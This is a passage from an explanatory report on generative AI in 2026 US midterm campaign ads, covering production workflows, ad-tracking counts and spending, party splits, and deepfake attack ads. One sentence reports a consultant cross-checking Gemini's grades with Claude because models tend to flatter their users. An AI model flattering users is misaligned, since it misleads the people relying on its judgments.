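# How generative AI changed campaign ad production in the 2026 US midterms

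## How a campaign ad is made, and where generative AI enters

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video from a written request or a sample. In the 2025–26 US election cycle, campaigns and political action committees (PACs, which raise money to spend on elections) began to use it routinely to write, voice, illustrate and film their ads. According to press reports from September and October 2026, it helped them make more ads, for more kinds of screen, faster and for less money. How much time it saves depends on which steps were slow before, so this section first describes how an ad is made without it.

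### The steps of a conventional spot

The standard television ad is the 30-second spot, and a sizable campaign rarely makes one by itself. It hires political consultants, people or firms that plan, make or place its communications. A chief strategist decides the ads' message and timing, a media firm writes and produces them, and a media buyer purchases the airtime. Campaigns hire these firms early in the election cycle, as Matthew Dowd, chief strategist of George W. Bush's 2004 campaign, explained in *How a Campaign Ad Gets Made* (Blake, 2016).

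An ad starts with research. The strategist uses polls and focus groups (small panels of voters who discuss their reactions) to develop a broad message about the candidate and the opponent. In 2004, George W. Bush's team decided early to present him as strong and decisive and John Kerry as a weak flip-flopper. Researchers also find votes and quotations to support attacks. The strategist then asks the media firm for ideas on a particular point, the firm sends proposals and scripts, and the campaign picks one. A 30-second script is only about 75 words, so typing it takes much less time than getting agreement from the campaign's senior staff, its lawyer and, quite often, the candidate's spouse.

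Where the footage comes from greatly affects how long an ad takes to make. Doug Heye, a Republican strategist, told Blake that an ad compiled from existing footage "goes very quickly", while one that needs the candidate has to wait until the candidate is free. Presidential campaigns often cannot wait. TV Technology's *The Political TV Advertising Lifecycle*, a trade-press account of the 2008 race, describes media teams working from an archive of speeches, voter testimonials, stock footage and news clips. They recorded a new voiceover, recut the footage and needed only the campaign manager's approval to send the ad out.

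For an ad that needs a shoot, Beverly Boy Productions' *The Political Video Production Timeline* sets out a 48-hour schedule for rush jobs. The company sells this service, so the schedule is best read as what a well-prepared crew can manage when nothing goes wrong. In the first four hours after the consultant approves the script, the producer finds a crew, secures a location and schedules the people who will appear. The next eight hours are for filming, though a candidate who simply talks to the camera may need only two or three. An editor then has eighteen hours to choose takes, add music, sound, graphics and headlines, and make one or two rounds of changes with the consultant. Ten hours go to compliance, which covers the "paid for by" notice that federal rules require, any state disclosure wording, each online platform's own rules, and captions. In the last eight hours, the editor renders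 the ad in every format and aspect ratio that the stations and platforms want and sends them the files.

Adwave, which sells fast-turnaround television ads, gives a much longer estimate of four to eight weeks for the traditional process. Larry Sabato, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, told TV Technology that a new ad took a week or longer to make and ship in 1981, and that by 2008 a campaign could do it overnight. Much of this disagreement comes from when each source starts counting. Adwave counts from the search for an agency and includes a week or two of developing concepts. Beverly Boy Productions counts from an approved script until the media buyer has the file, and in 2008 a buyer still needed one or two days to get a new ad on air. Both companies have a reason to prefer their own number. A claim that AI has cut the work from weeks to hours may therefore compare an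 ad made on a relaxed schedule with a rushed one, which campaigns could already make quickly without AI.

### Which tools do which steps

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can do much of the written work. They can summarize an opponent's record, draft a script, write twenty alternative openings or turn a script into a list of shots. Campaign staff mostly use the same general-purpose products as everyone else. Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* (2026) reported on an online survey of 68 people in the business, split roughly equally between the parties. Among the Democrats, 82 percent named Anthropic's Claude as their model of choice. Among the Republicans, 74 percent said OpenAI's ChatGPT was their most-used tool, and about 45 percent used Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Each percentage is based on thirty-odd answers, so the survey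 shows little beyond which tools are in use.

Trent Wisecup, creative director at the consulting firm FP1 Strategies, describes one such routine in unusual detail in *AI Didn't Make Me Faster. It Made Me Better* (2026). He gave Google's Gemini 125 of his own award-winning ads as a reference. On big campaigns he revises each script until Gemini grades it an A, then runs it through Claude as well, because these models tend to flatter their users. For important projects he also has the software play a panel of typical voters, with jobs, hometowns and marital status, and tests messages on them. Simulated panels are appealing because campaigns, as Dowd told Blake, seldom find time to show a finished ad to a focus group. Wisecup rates the panels as equal to the best focus groups he has sat in on, but he reports no comparison with real voters. He used to need about five minutes to write a script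 that a client would approve, and AI has added hours to his week.

Image generators make still pictures from descriptions. A media firm can use them for storyboards (the sketched sequences of shots that a client approves before filming), backgrounds, or pictures in the finished ad. Wisecup uses Google's Nano Banana to make portraits of his imaginary voters so that he can picture them as he writes.

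Video generators do the same for moving pictures, usually a few seconds at a time, and can replace a camera crew. A well-known early example from outside politics is a commercial that Kalshi, a company that runs a market for bets on future events, ran during the 2025 NBA Finals. According to the marketing agency Centric DXB, an AI filmmaker made it in about two days for roughly $2,000. The filmmaker had language models write the script and shot list, fed the resulting descriptions into Google's video generator, Veo 3, and joined the best clips together. DesignRush's *The Best 5 AI Advertising Campaigns This Year* adds that it took 300 to 400 attempts to get 15 usable clips. Someone therefore still had to review at least 20 attempts for each usable clip. Both accounts come from marketing sites with an interest in the story, but they agree on the method.

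A speech generator can read the script in an invented voice, so the campaign doesn't need to record a voice actor and the editor can change a line at any time. Voice cloning imitates a particular person from a recorded sample. A candidate can use it to correct a word without returning to the studio, and an opponent can use it to fake a statement the candidate never made. Translation software can put the script into Spanish or Vietnamese for a cloned voice to read. Editing programs can also refit a wide television picture to a phone's tall screen, sometimes by generating the missing parts of the scene. These tools produce finished versions of the same ad that differ in wording, images, language, length or shape.

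A video generator that worked instantly and replaced the shoot and its preparation would save twelve of the 48 hours in the timetable. Other tools could shorten the eighteen hours of editing and part of the eight for formatting and delivery. The ten hours of compliance are harder to shorten, because a lawyer or consultant has to answer for the result and software can't speed up a candidate's reply. The savings should be larger when a campaign wants many versions of an ad it has already approved, because people have made most of the decisions by then.

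### Uses that viewers see, and uses they do not

In the Campaigns & Elections survey, 59 percent of respondents said they used AI to draft copy and 53 percent to generate material for ads. Katie Harbath, one of the consultants behind the survey, concluded that most of the use was behind the scenes, in research, communications and general productivity. Viewers can't tell from the finished ad that its script began in ChatGPT, or that an editor assembled a rough cut with AI help and then replaced it with real footage, so counts of AI-made ads based on watching them miss these uses.

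The public argues about the visible uses of AI. Some are plainly invented scenery, such as a crowd or a ruined street. Others are deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic video, images or audio of people doing or saying things they did not do or say. *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) describes several from the autumn of 2026. In Texas, an ad from the Republican Ken Paxton showed the Democrat James Talarico at a desk, rewriting the Book of Genesis to include six genders. Another deepfake showed Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat, taking leftover cake at a birthday party. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, circulated videos of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, gardening together as they plotted to raise costs. He defended his AI ads as clearly labeled satire. People in the business consider deepfakes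 one of the riskier uses of AI. When two ad makers discussed AI at Campaigns & Elections' *Election Briefing* (2026) in August, they spent much of the conversation on the dangers of generating a candidate's likeness.

### Making an ad and showing it

A campaign pays to produce an ad and then to place it. Placement, also called the media buy, is the purchase of airtime or online space, and for a television campaign it usually costs far more than production. Buyers measure it in gross rating points. One point equals one percent of the audience seeing the ad once, so 1,000 points means the average viewer sees it about ten times. Former consultant Doug Bailey told the Center for Public Integrity in the mid-2000s that 500 points a week had seemed close to excessive in the 1970s, but that 3,000 had become common in the last weeks of a contested race. Bailey attributed the increase to consultants,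 who earned more when their clients bought more airtime, while others in the trade blamed distracted viewers.

The ads themselves were cheap by comparison. John Brabender, a Republican consultant, put the typical budget for a political ad in those years at $20,000, when a polished product commercial could cost $1 million. Today, at the low end of the market, Beverly Boy Productions quotes $2,000 to $8,000 for a simple 15-second online spot, with a half-day shoot and a crew of one or two.

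Suppose a spot costs $20,000 to make. For a Senate campaign that spends $1 million to air it, production is about 2 percent of the total, so getting the ad for free would barely change the budget. A down-ballot campaign (one for a lower office, such as state legislator, county commissioner or school board member) may have $5,000 for everything. It could afford some placement on connected TV, which is television streamed over the internet through apps and smart TVs, but it could not afford to make the ad. Cheap production therefore matters far more to the down-ballot campaign. It also matters to a large campaign that wants many versions of an ad, because thirty versions can share one media buy but each adds to the production cost. Josh Bramlett, who teaches advertising at the University of Alabama, told Rahmanan that a campaign can make dozens of digital variations and test which ones draw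 the most engagement.

The price of placement also depends on who is buying. In the 60 days before a general election, a station must give candidates its "lowest unit charge", the rate its most favored commercial customer pays for the same kind of slot. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that PACs and other groups outside the candidate's campaign pay multiple times the candidate rate.

Whether party ads qualified for the low rate was disputed in 2026. In March the broadcasting regulator, the FCC (2026), advised stations that the rate also covered ads that parties coordinate with federal candidates, along with committees that raise money jointly with those candidates. An appeals court rejected that reading in late August, but the Supreme Court restored it on September 4, just as the 60-day window before the election was beginning, according to TVREV's *Local TV's Political Ad Boom Comes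 With A New Pricing Catch* (2026). Lerman Senter's *Lowest Unit Charge Applies to Political Parties and Committees*, a law firm's note on the order, does not list super PACs among the buyers entitled to the rate. Super PACs may raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate their ads with a candidate. On June 30 the Supreme Court had also struck down the limits on coordinated party spending, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). That decision did not change the separate limits on outside groups, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court strikes down caps on political party spending with candidates*.

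These rules also affect production. A super PAC cannot ask the candidate it supports to film with it, so it has always relied on archive footage, stock pictures and graphics. Generated scenes fit easily into this process. The money saved matters little to a group that pays the highest airtime rates, so the attraction is more likely to be speed, or pictures that no archive contains.

### From the 2023 Republican ad to the 2026 midterms

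Accounts of AI in campaign ads usually start in April 2023, when the Republican National Committee answered Joe Biden's re-election announcement with a video of a dystopian second term. The video posed "what if" questions over AI-generated images, and small type in the corner read "Built entirely with AI imagery." Some people call it the first AI-generated political ad, but Michelle Nelson, an advertising professor at the University of Illinois, thought that hard to prove (interview in Yoksoulian, *How will generative artificial intelligence affect political advertising in 2024?*). She also mentioned a spoof on the television program *The Daily Show* that used a synthetic Biden voice. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts spending on such ads in the previous election cycle at virtually nothing. Video generators then improved quickly. The Kalshi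 commercial showed in June 2025 that they could fill a national television slot, and Google built a later version of Veo into its advertising service in April 2026. By August 2026 Campaigns & Elections was reporting that fully AI-generated political spots had become more common within weeks, and by October the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had counted 220 ads generated or enhanced with AI.

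## Tracking of aired ads: how many were made with AI

The Wesleyan Media Project's list of 220 ads is the closest thing to a national count of ads made wholly or partly with AI. The project, directed by political scientists at Wesleyan University, Bowdoin College and Washington State University, began publishing figures on AI in May 2026. The totals that Fortune, Campaigns & Elections and Futurism printed that autumn all come from this list.

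### How the project finds the ads

The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) gives the fullest account of the method. The project counts an ad if it carries a label saying that AI was used to make it, or if a news outlet or AdImpact has reported AI content in it. AdImpact is the commercial firm whose ad tracking and cost estimates underlie most published figures on campaign advertising. The project's own coders, who watch ads and record what is in them, also flag ads that probably use AI, and the project's team must confirm these before they count. All of these methods depend on a sponsor disclosing the use of AI or on somebody noticing it.

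Rogelberg pointed out that the category ranges from ads that use a generated handshake in place of stock footage to ads that show a fake of an opposing candidate. Each counts as one ad on the list.

For each ad on the list, the project uses AdImpact's estimate of how much the sponsor has spent to run it on broadcast television, connected TV and digital platforms. Nobody has checked these estimates against the campaigns' invoices. The total can rise even in a week when the coders find no new ads, because sponsors may still be spending money to run ads already on the list.

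### The counts from May to November

The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) published its first count of ads made with AI on May 28, listing 33 ads and $19.7 million in spending. Twenty of them had premiered since the beginning of April. By September 4, the count had reached 164 ads and just under $80 million. The project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), published on October 15, gave the next total, $137 million through October 11. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, added that this total covered 220 ads in 34 states, and that the project had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 cycle.

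The post-election total, $187 million, is less well documented. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) is a two-sentence summary of an article that Loreben Tuquero wrote for Poynter, a journalism institute. It doesn't mention the Wesleyan project, but it says the total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That fits the project's baseline, so the number very probably belongs to the same series. In late November, the newest item on the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) list of releases was dated October 30, before the election.

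| Published | AI-made ads | Estimated spending | Average per ad | Republican share (ads / spending) | Democratic share (ads / spending) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 cycle | – | under $50,000 | – | – | – | Greenwood |
| May 28, 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | $597,000 | 70% / – | 18% / – | Wesleyan Media Project |
| September 4, 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | $488,000 | 80% / 83% | 11% / 14% | Wesleyan Media Project |
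| October 15, 2026 | 220 | over $137 million | $623,000 | 81% / 88% | 12% / – | Greenwood; Rogelberg |
| November 12, 2026 | – | $187 million | – | 90% / – | – | Deck |

The dates in the table are publication dates, and the list does not grow smoothly between them. On October 6, the project's directors reported almost 170 ads and $80 million in spending in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, by Franz and Ridout (2026) and their colleague Erika Franklin Fowler. Nine days later, the published totals were 220 ads and $137 million. The article must have used a total about a month old, because sponsors did not spend $57 million on AI-made ads in nine days. Plotting the two totals by publication date would therefore show a false surge.

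### What the dollars pay for

The $137 million is an estimate of what sponsors spent to run these ads, so it indicates how widely the ads were shown but doesn't include what they cost to make. A spot with $1 million of airtime would add $1 million to the total whether a PAC generated it in an afternoon for $50 or filmed it with a full crew and used AI for one background.

AdImpact's $137 million total excludes production costs, but including them would add little. At the $20,000 that John Brabender gave as a typical budget in the mid-2000s, making 220 ads in the conventional way would cost $4.4 million, or about 3 percent of that total. It is therefore a mistake to treat the total as the size of an AI industry, as *Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop* (Wilkins, 2026) does in Futurism when it calls AI election ads a "hundred-million dollar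 business". Most of the money goes to television stations, streaming services and online platforms, which charge for the slot however the ad was made.

Dividing $137 million by 220 gives an average of about $623,000 an ad, far more than a campaign for state legislator or school board could afford, so these ads come mostly from well-funded campaigns and groups in large races. The average is a poor guide to the typical ad, since a few heavily aired spots can raise it. One of Wilkins's examples, an ad from the PAC Make Oklahoma Great Again, shows Mike Mazzei, a Republican candidate for governor, embracing an AI-generated Hillary Clinton. The PAC had spent a little over $200,000 on television time for it, about a third of the average.

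Average spending per ad fell between May and September and then rose again. Over the summer, the project added 131 ads and the total spending it tracked rose by about $60 million, or $460,000 per added ad. It then added another 56 ads, and the total rose by $57 million, or roughly $1 million per added ad, though part of that money must have gone to ads already on the list. The rest of the pattern would make sense if the coders spent the summer catching up on smaller ads and the general election then brought large buys.

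None of this shows whether AI led campaigns to make more ads. Testing that would require counting the different ads each campaign ran, with and without AI, and comparing those counts with earlier years. The project's AI figures don't include such a comparison, and 220 ads is not a large number for a whole cycle.

### The share of all ad spending

Total ad spending for the cycle had passed $7 billion by October 29, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). The $137 million counted for AI ads is just under 2 percent of that, but the AI count stops on October 11, and campaigns spend heavily in October. The Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* had put total spending at almost $3 billion through August 9. Interpolating between the two totals gives roughly $6 billion by October 11, and an AI share of about 2.3 percent.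 The post-election figure of $187 million would be at most 2.7 percent of $7 billion, or 1.6 percent of the $11.6 billion that AdImpact projected for political advertising in the whole cycle, a figure that appears with its *Republicans Hold Aired Spend Advantage in Senate Battlegrounds*. By any of these measures, about 97 or 98 percent of spending went to ads in which the project had identified no AI.

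Wilkins arrived at a very different figure, nearly a quarter of all spending on midterm ads, by dividing an AI total of $137 million by $565 million. But the two totals cover different periods and races. The $565 million, from a March 5 release by the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), covers only House and Senate races from January 1, 2025 to March 1, 2026. The AI total runs for another seven months, through the most expensive part of the campaign, and includes races for governor, such as the Oklahoma contest in Wilkins's example. Races for governor had taken another $455 million by March 1. Adding that spending lowers the share to 13 percent, and extending the total to October lowers it to about 2 percent, which makes "nearly a quarter" more than ten times too high.

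The share at the earlier dates is less certain. In late May the project put spending on congressional and governors' races at just under $2 billion, so the $19.7 million spent on AI-made ads was 1 percent. For September 4 the nearest total is from August 9, which gives a share of 2.7 percent, but that is too high because the AI figure includes almost four more weeks of advertising. A reasonable allowance for those weeks lowers the share to about 2 percent, much the same as in October. Spending on AI-made ads grew by 70 percent over the next five weeks mainly because spending on all political ads was growing about as fast.

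In 2024, practically none of the advertising on air was made with AI. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump and Harris Even in TV Ad Spots This Past Week* (2024) counted nearly $4.5 billion of television and radio advertising in federal and governors' races that cycle. Spending of $50,000 would be about one dollar in every 90,000 of that total.

### The split between the parties

Republican sponsors accounted for most of the ads on the list from the start, with 70 percent in May and about 80 percent in September and October. Their share of the spending was higher, at 83 percent in September and 88 percent in October. Democratic sponsors accounted for between 11 and 18 percent of the ads. The rest came from independent candidates and issue groups, which Wilkins counts as Democratic in his split of 80 percent Republican and 20 percent Democratic.

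Republicans also spent more on advertising overall that autumn, but not by nearly enough to explain this. In Senate races between September 28 and October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project attributed $267 million in spending to the Republican side and $196 million to the Democratic side, a Republican share of 58 percent. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, attributes the difference in AI use to Republicans' more favorable view of the technology.

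In September, Democrats accounted for about 18 of the 164 AI-made ads (11 percent) and about $11 million of the $80 million spent on them (14 percent). That averages about $620,000 per ad, compared with about $510,000 for Republicans. By October, the Republican average had risen to nearly $680,000, while the roughly 42 ads from everyone else averaged under $400,000.

Spending figures also overstate how often viewers saw the Republican ads. Ridout noted in October that Republicans were relying more than Democrats on outside groups, which pay higher rates for airtime. Nir (2026), in *Why the GOP's spending advantage is nowhere near as big*, analyzed AdImpact's data on nine competitive Senate races. Through the end of September, Republicans had 60 percent of the spending but only 54 percent of the airings, about 290,000 to the Democrats' 250,000. Republicans got roughly a quarter fewer airings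 per dollar than Democrats. If the same gap applied to AI-made ads, and everyone else paid what Democrats paid, the Republican 88 percent of spending would still be about 85 percent of airings.

The 90 percent in Deck's summary is hard to reconcile with the rest of the series if it refers to the number of ads. In October, about 42 of the 220 ads came from sponsors who were not Republican. For those 42 to make up only 10 percent, the list would have to have grown to about 420 ads by the election, with only Republican ads added, while spending rose by just over a third. As a share of spending, 90 percent would be a small increase from 88 percent in October. The most likely explanation is that someone misreported a share of spending as a share of ads, though Poynter may also have grouped the sponsors differently.

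### How much of the rise is real

Between the May and October counts, the number of ads made with AI and the spending on them both rose about sevenfold. The election calendar explains a good part of this, since spending on all political ads roughly tripled over the same months. The rest of the increase in spending came from AI's share of the total, which rose from 1 percent to a little over 2 percent.

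Better detection could account for much of that doubling. In May the project said that its coders had only just started looking for AI and had not caught up with recent ads. It described them then as watching for deepfakes, and by September as watching for AI visuals of any kind as well. Ads with an AI label are easier to recognize, so their growth provides a rough check. There were about 16 of them in May and 59 in October, 3.7 times as many. Had the whole list grown at that rate, it would have reached about 122 ads in October instead of 220. By this estimate, better detection could explain up to half of the increase in the number of ads. If the same were true of spending, AI's share of ad spending might hardly have changed between late May and October.

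This check could be wrong in either direction. If sponsors became less willing to label their ads, more of the growth was real. But coders who were behind in May must have missed some labeled ads too, so even the 3.7 is probably too high. Twenty of the first 33 ads appeared within two months in the spring, which suggests some real growth, although recent ads may also have been the easiest to find through news reports.

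The evidence for a rise since 2024 is much stronger. The project called its AI tracking a new line of analysis in May 2026, so its staff probably did not search the 2024 ads as thoroughly, and the 2024 figure of $50,000 may be far too low. Even if they found only one dollar in every hundred, the true figure would be at most $5 million, and the October total would still be 27 times as large. Other observers also saw little AI in 2024. Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, concluded for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that AI had not defined the campaign.

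Every count in the series is too low because some uses of AI are hidden, as the project says in each release. No federal rule requires an AI label, and only 30 states had such a rule, according to Greenwood. Michael Franz, another of the directors, said in May that the team could catch obvious deepfakes, such as one from the Maine governor's race in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back as the candidate holds a pile of cash. The team missed less obvious uses. Fowler told the New York Times, in remarks quoted by Wilkins, that without a label on some of these ads "it would be hard to know that AI was there."

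It is unclear how many AI-made ads the counts miss. In the Campaigns & Elections survey, 53 percent of respondents said they used AI to generate material for ads, yet the ads on the list account for about 2 percent of spending. These figures measure different things, since a consultant who has tried an image generator once can answer yes, but the gap is wide enough that the true total could be several times the published one. The missed ads are unlikely to have made the rise look larger than it was. Generated video has become more realistic and harder to spot, so the project may well be missing a larger share of AI-made ads than it did in 2024, in which case actual use grew faster than the counts.

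The breadth of the category has the opposite effect, because an ad with one generated handshake counts the same as an ad with no real footage, and the published totals don't separate them. The $137 million total therefore overstates spending on fully synthetic ads by an unknown amount. The trend could also be affected, since the search included subtler uses after May. If all 33 ads in May were blatant fabrications and half of October's 220 were light retouching, blatant fabrications would have risen from 33 to 110, a little more than threefold instead of almost sevenfold. Most of that difference would overlap with the effect of better detection, so adding the two corrections would count most of it twice. Neither correction matters much for the comparison with 2024, where halving the October figure would still leave an increase of more than a thousandfold.

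For small campaigns, the largest gap in the tracking is cheap local and online ads. Journalists write about Senate races far more than about county commissions, and the digital category in the project's general ad totals covers only four companies: Meta, Google, Snapchat and X. If a school board candidate generates a video and posts it without paying to promote it, there is no placement to estimate. Leaving out cheap ads could make the count far too low while barely changing the spending total. Ten thousand ads with $500 of placement each would add $5 million, less than 4 percent of the $137 million total, but would raise the count from 220 to more than 10,000.

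## Accounts of single productions: how long AI-made ads took and what they cost

Accounts of particular ads can show how many hours an ad took and what its maker charged, which counts and spending totals can't. For the political ads of 2025–26, these accounts contain little of that information. Reporters described in detail what the ads showed but seldom learned how the campaigns made them. The clearest figures for both time and money still come from the Kalshi commercial, which had nothing to do with an election.

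### The Kalshi commercial as a yardstick

When a clip came out wrong, the filmmaker, PJ Accetturo, put its description back into Gemini and asked for changes, according to Michigan Public's *An AI video ad is making a splash* (2025). If he worked two eight-hour days, he made one of his 300 to 400 attempts every two or three minutes. Most of the job must have been describing shots and rejecting the results.

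In his newsletter *I can’t believe Disney allowed us to run this AI ad*, Accetturo contrasts his two days with the "$400K+ 2-month-long productions" that aired beside his ad. A podcast from Wrapbook, which sells payroll software to film producers, compares his $2,000 with spots that cost $400,000 to $500,000. By those figures, the AI ad took about 1/30 as long to make and cost at most 1/200 as much.

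But those other spots were for different companies, and there seems to be no estimate for filming Accetturo's own script. They are also the wrong comparison for political ads. John Brabender considered $20,000 typical for a political ad, so $2,000 is a tenth of the usual cost, which is still a large saving. There is no time saving compared with Beverly Boy Productions' 48-hour rush job, which includes the legal checks and delivery to stations.

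It is also unclear whether the $2,000 includes any pay for Accetturo. Two days of his labor at $1,000 a day would have used up the whole sum. He warned that the low price did not mean anyone could do the work, so a junior staffer with the same tools would probably need more than two days.

### Attack ads and what they replaced

In September 2025, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's campaign arm for Senate races, released a fully AI-generated ad attacking Roy Cooper, the Democratic Senate candidate in North Carolina. An NRSC spokesperson told the news site NOTUS that AI can save "thousands of dollars and hours, if not days, of work".

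That is about as close as any maker of these political ads has come to giving a number. The spokesperson was describing AI in the committee's work generally and claimed savings of only thousands of dollars, despite having a reason to make them sound large, since the remark presented AI as careful use of donors' money. *The 2026 Midterms Are Where AI Meets the TV Ad* (2026), an industry contributor's article in Campaigns & Elections, goes much further and says that AI shortens production "from weeks to hours".

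The Paxton campaign's ad about the Book of Genesis, one of the best-known of the cycle, used AI to generate both James Talarico's image and his voice. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, writes that the script quotes Talarico's real remarks in an absurd setting, while Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated. Both can be right if the campaign built an invented speech around real remarks. Dale Leal also noticed that Talarico begins writing with a pen and ends up drawing his own crowned face in crayon, which could be a joke or an uncorrected mistake. There appears to be no public figure for the ad's production time or cost.

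Two other ads used the same technique but made up less. In March 2026, an NRSC ad showed an AI-generated Talarico reading posts he had written on X, as PolitiFact (2026) reported. A Republican ad in Maine showed an AI-generated, shirtless Graham Platner, the Democratic Senate candidate, reading Reddit posts from 10 to 15 years earlier, according to the Bangor Daily News (2026).

AI probably saved very little time on this ad. Talarico would have refused to read these lines on camera, so without AI the NRSC would have put the posts on screen over existing footage and hired a narrator to read them. That kind of ad needs no shoot, and Doug Heye said it "goes very quickly". A convincing deepfake of the same posts needs a likeness, a cloned voice and somebody to check that the lips match, so it may well take longer to make than the ad it replaced.

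Other ads presented accusations as scenes. Before the Republican primary in northern Kentucky in May 2026, a PAC called MAGA KY attacked Representative Thomas Massie with generated images of him holding hands, dining and standing in a hotel lobby with two progressive Democrats, Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. James (2026), in *Massie blasts AI ad as 'disgusting and defamatory'*, compares the ad's style to an exposé. A PAC supporting Massie used AI in an ad accusing his opponent, the retired Navy SEAL Ed Gallrein, of running away while Trump was in the foxhole. WKMS's *AI 'deepfake' ads attack Massie and Gallrein in northern Kentucky GOP primary* (2026) covers that ad and others.

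Filming the hotel scene would have required three lookalikes and a rented lobby, and a PAC probably wouldn't have gone to that trouble. It would more likely have pasted photographs of the three politicians side by side, as attack ads have done for decades. AI therefore gave the sponsor a scene it would probably have done without. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), wrote that AI let Republican sponsors show their opponents alongside polarizing Democrats.

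MAGA KY had spent $5.6 million on ads in the race by the second week of May, according to Axios' *Inside the wild fight to oust a top GOP Trump critic* (2026). If AI had saved the group the entire $20,000 cost of a conventional ad, the saving would have been less than half a percent of that total.

Reported prices for such ads may include placement as well as production. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reports that the Republican PAC Citizens for Sanity paid six figures for an ad campaign centered on a 15-second deepfake of Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of a show tune. Most of that money presumably bought placement, since spending it all on producing the video would have cost more than $6,000 a second.

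### Ordinary scenes, where AI can replace a shoot

According to the Washington Examiner's article, AI appears almost exclusively in attack ads. Andrew Cuomo's first general-election ad in the 2025 race for mayor of New York City was an exception. In it, Cuomo appeared as a subway driver, a stock trader and a window cleaner, and said that there were many jobs he couldn't do but that he was ready to be mayor.

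Cuomo's ad is a better test of what AI can save, because a campaign could have filmed every scene. It would have needed a train cab, a trading floor and a window-cleaning platform, with permission and insurance for each, and Cuomo at all three. Beverly Boy's rush schedule has one eight-hour block for filming, which would hardly be enough. AI very likely saved the campaign a day or two of shooting, several days of arrangements and a lot of the candidate's time. Mamdani, Cuomo's main opponent, attacked the ad for using AI in place of filmmakers.

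Cuomo's spokesperson, Rich Azzopardi, gave NOTUS a different reason for using AI. He said the campaign wanted to stand out because ads for the New Jersey governor's race were filling the city's airwaves, and that it chose the "uncanny valley of cartoonishness" on purpose. He did not say how many hours the work took or what it cost, so the size of the saving is a guess based on what the scenes would have required without AI.

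Some candidates used the same approach for more fanciful scenes. *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) includes a largely AI-generated video that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, put out of himself boxing with Donald Trump. AI can also replace an ordinary stock clip, such as a handshake. Stock libraries license such clips for tens or hundreds of dollars, and an editor can download one in minutes. Generating the handshake might save only tens of dollars, and could take longer if the first few attempts have errors such as extra fingers.

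### The El-Sayed filing

Outside groups that spend money on a federal race must report their payments to the Federal Election Commission and state the purpose of each. Some groups list production and placement separately, and these reports are the closest public record to an invoice for a political ad.

A filing from September 14, 2026, reports $92,187.50 spent against Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan. EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026) breaks the sum into $80,000 for "media", which in this trade normally means placement, and $12,187.50 for "media production". The total is therefore more than seven times the production cost.

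It is less certain whether the $12,187.50 paid for an AI-made ad. EconoTimes reports the filing directly after describing a video from The Front Line Action, in which AI-generated scenes show cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". But it doesn't say who submitted the filing, and the filing doesn't identify a particular ad, only the date the material reached the public, September 12. The payment could have been for this video, a different one or several.

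If it did pay for the AI video, the price would be about six times Kalshi's. That is more than the $2,000 to $8,000 that Beverly Boy quotes for a simple filmed 15-second spot, but less than Brabender's $20,000, or more than $30,000 in today's money. The group could therefore have saved more than half, or nothing at all, depending on what sort of ad it would otherwise have ordered.

Filings are also a limited guide to production costs because they record what a group paid a vendor, and the vendor's own costs may have been much lower. A media firm that generates an ad in an afternoon can still charge its usual fee and keep the savings. Filings could then show steady prices for years while the cost of making ads fell sharply.

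Production was 13 percent of this spending, compared with about 2 percent for a Senate campaign that spends $1 million to place a $20,000 ad. A free ad would have let the group buy 15 percent more placement, a useful gain on a buy this small.

### Where the hours go

AI can save the most on filming, but only if the campaign would otherwise have filmed something, as in Cuomo's case. The savings on voiceover are smaller and come mainly from corrections, since rebooking a narrator because a lawyer changed one word can take half a day.

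AI's effect on revisions is harder to judge. In a conventional ad, a client who dislikes the candidate's jacket has to accept it or pay for another shoot. Accetturo could rewrite the description and try again within minutes. But a new attempt may change things the client had already approved, so someone has to check for that. His rejected attempts are the best available measure of how much work faulty footage causes. The low price of each attempt also encourages people to make more of them, which may help explain Trent Wisecup's longer working week.

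Approval takes at least as long as before, because a lawyer has more to consider in a deepfake than in a news clip. Massie called the MAGA KY ad "disgusting and defamatory", and before releasing such an ad, a PAC has to consider whether a court might find it defamatory.

Station clearance adds another check, mainly on outside groups. Federal law forbids broadcast stations to censor a candidate's own ad. Stations may refuse a PAC's ad, and they can be sued if they air one that defames someone, so their lawyers have good reason to ask for evidence. Commercial ads go through a similar review. Accetturo says in his newsletter that one of his Kalshi shots was not approved for television. An invented scene of a congressman checking into a hotel with two colleagues will probably take longer to clear than a clip of a floor vote.

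When an outside group makes a deepfake, AI speeds up steps that were often quick already and may lengthen the slow ones. A campaign that generates a harmless scene of its own candidate benefits much more, because it avoids the shoot and has few legal concerns.

### Rapid response

Speed matters more for ads that answer the day's news than for any other political ads, because they lose value by the hour. These ads used to depend on available footage, so if a politician made a damaging remark to a newspaper reporter, the opposing side had the quotation but no video of it.

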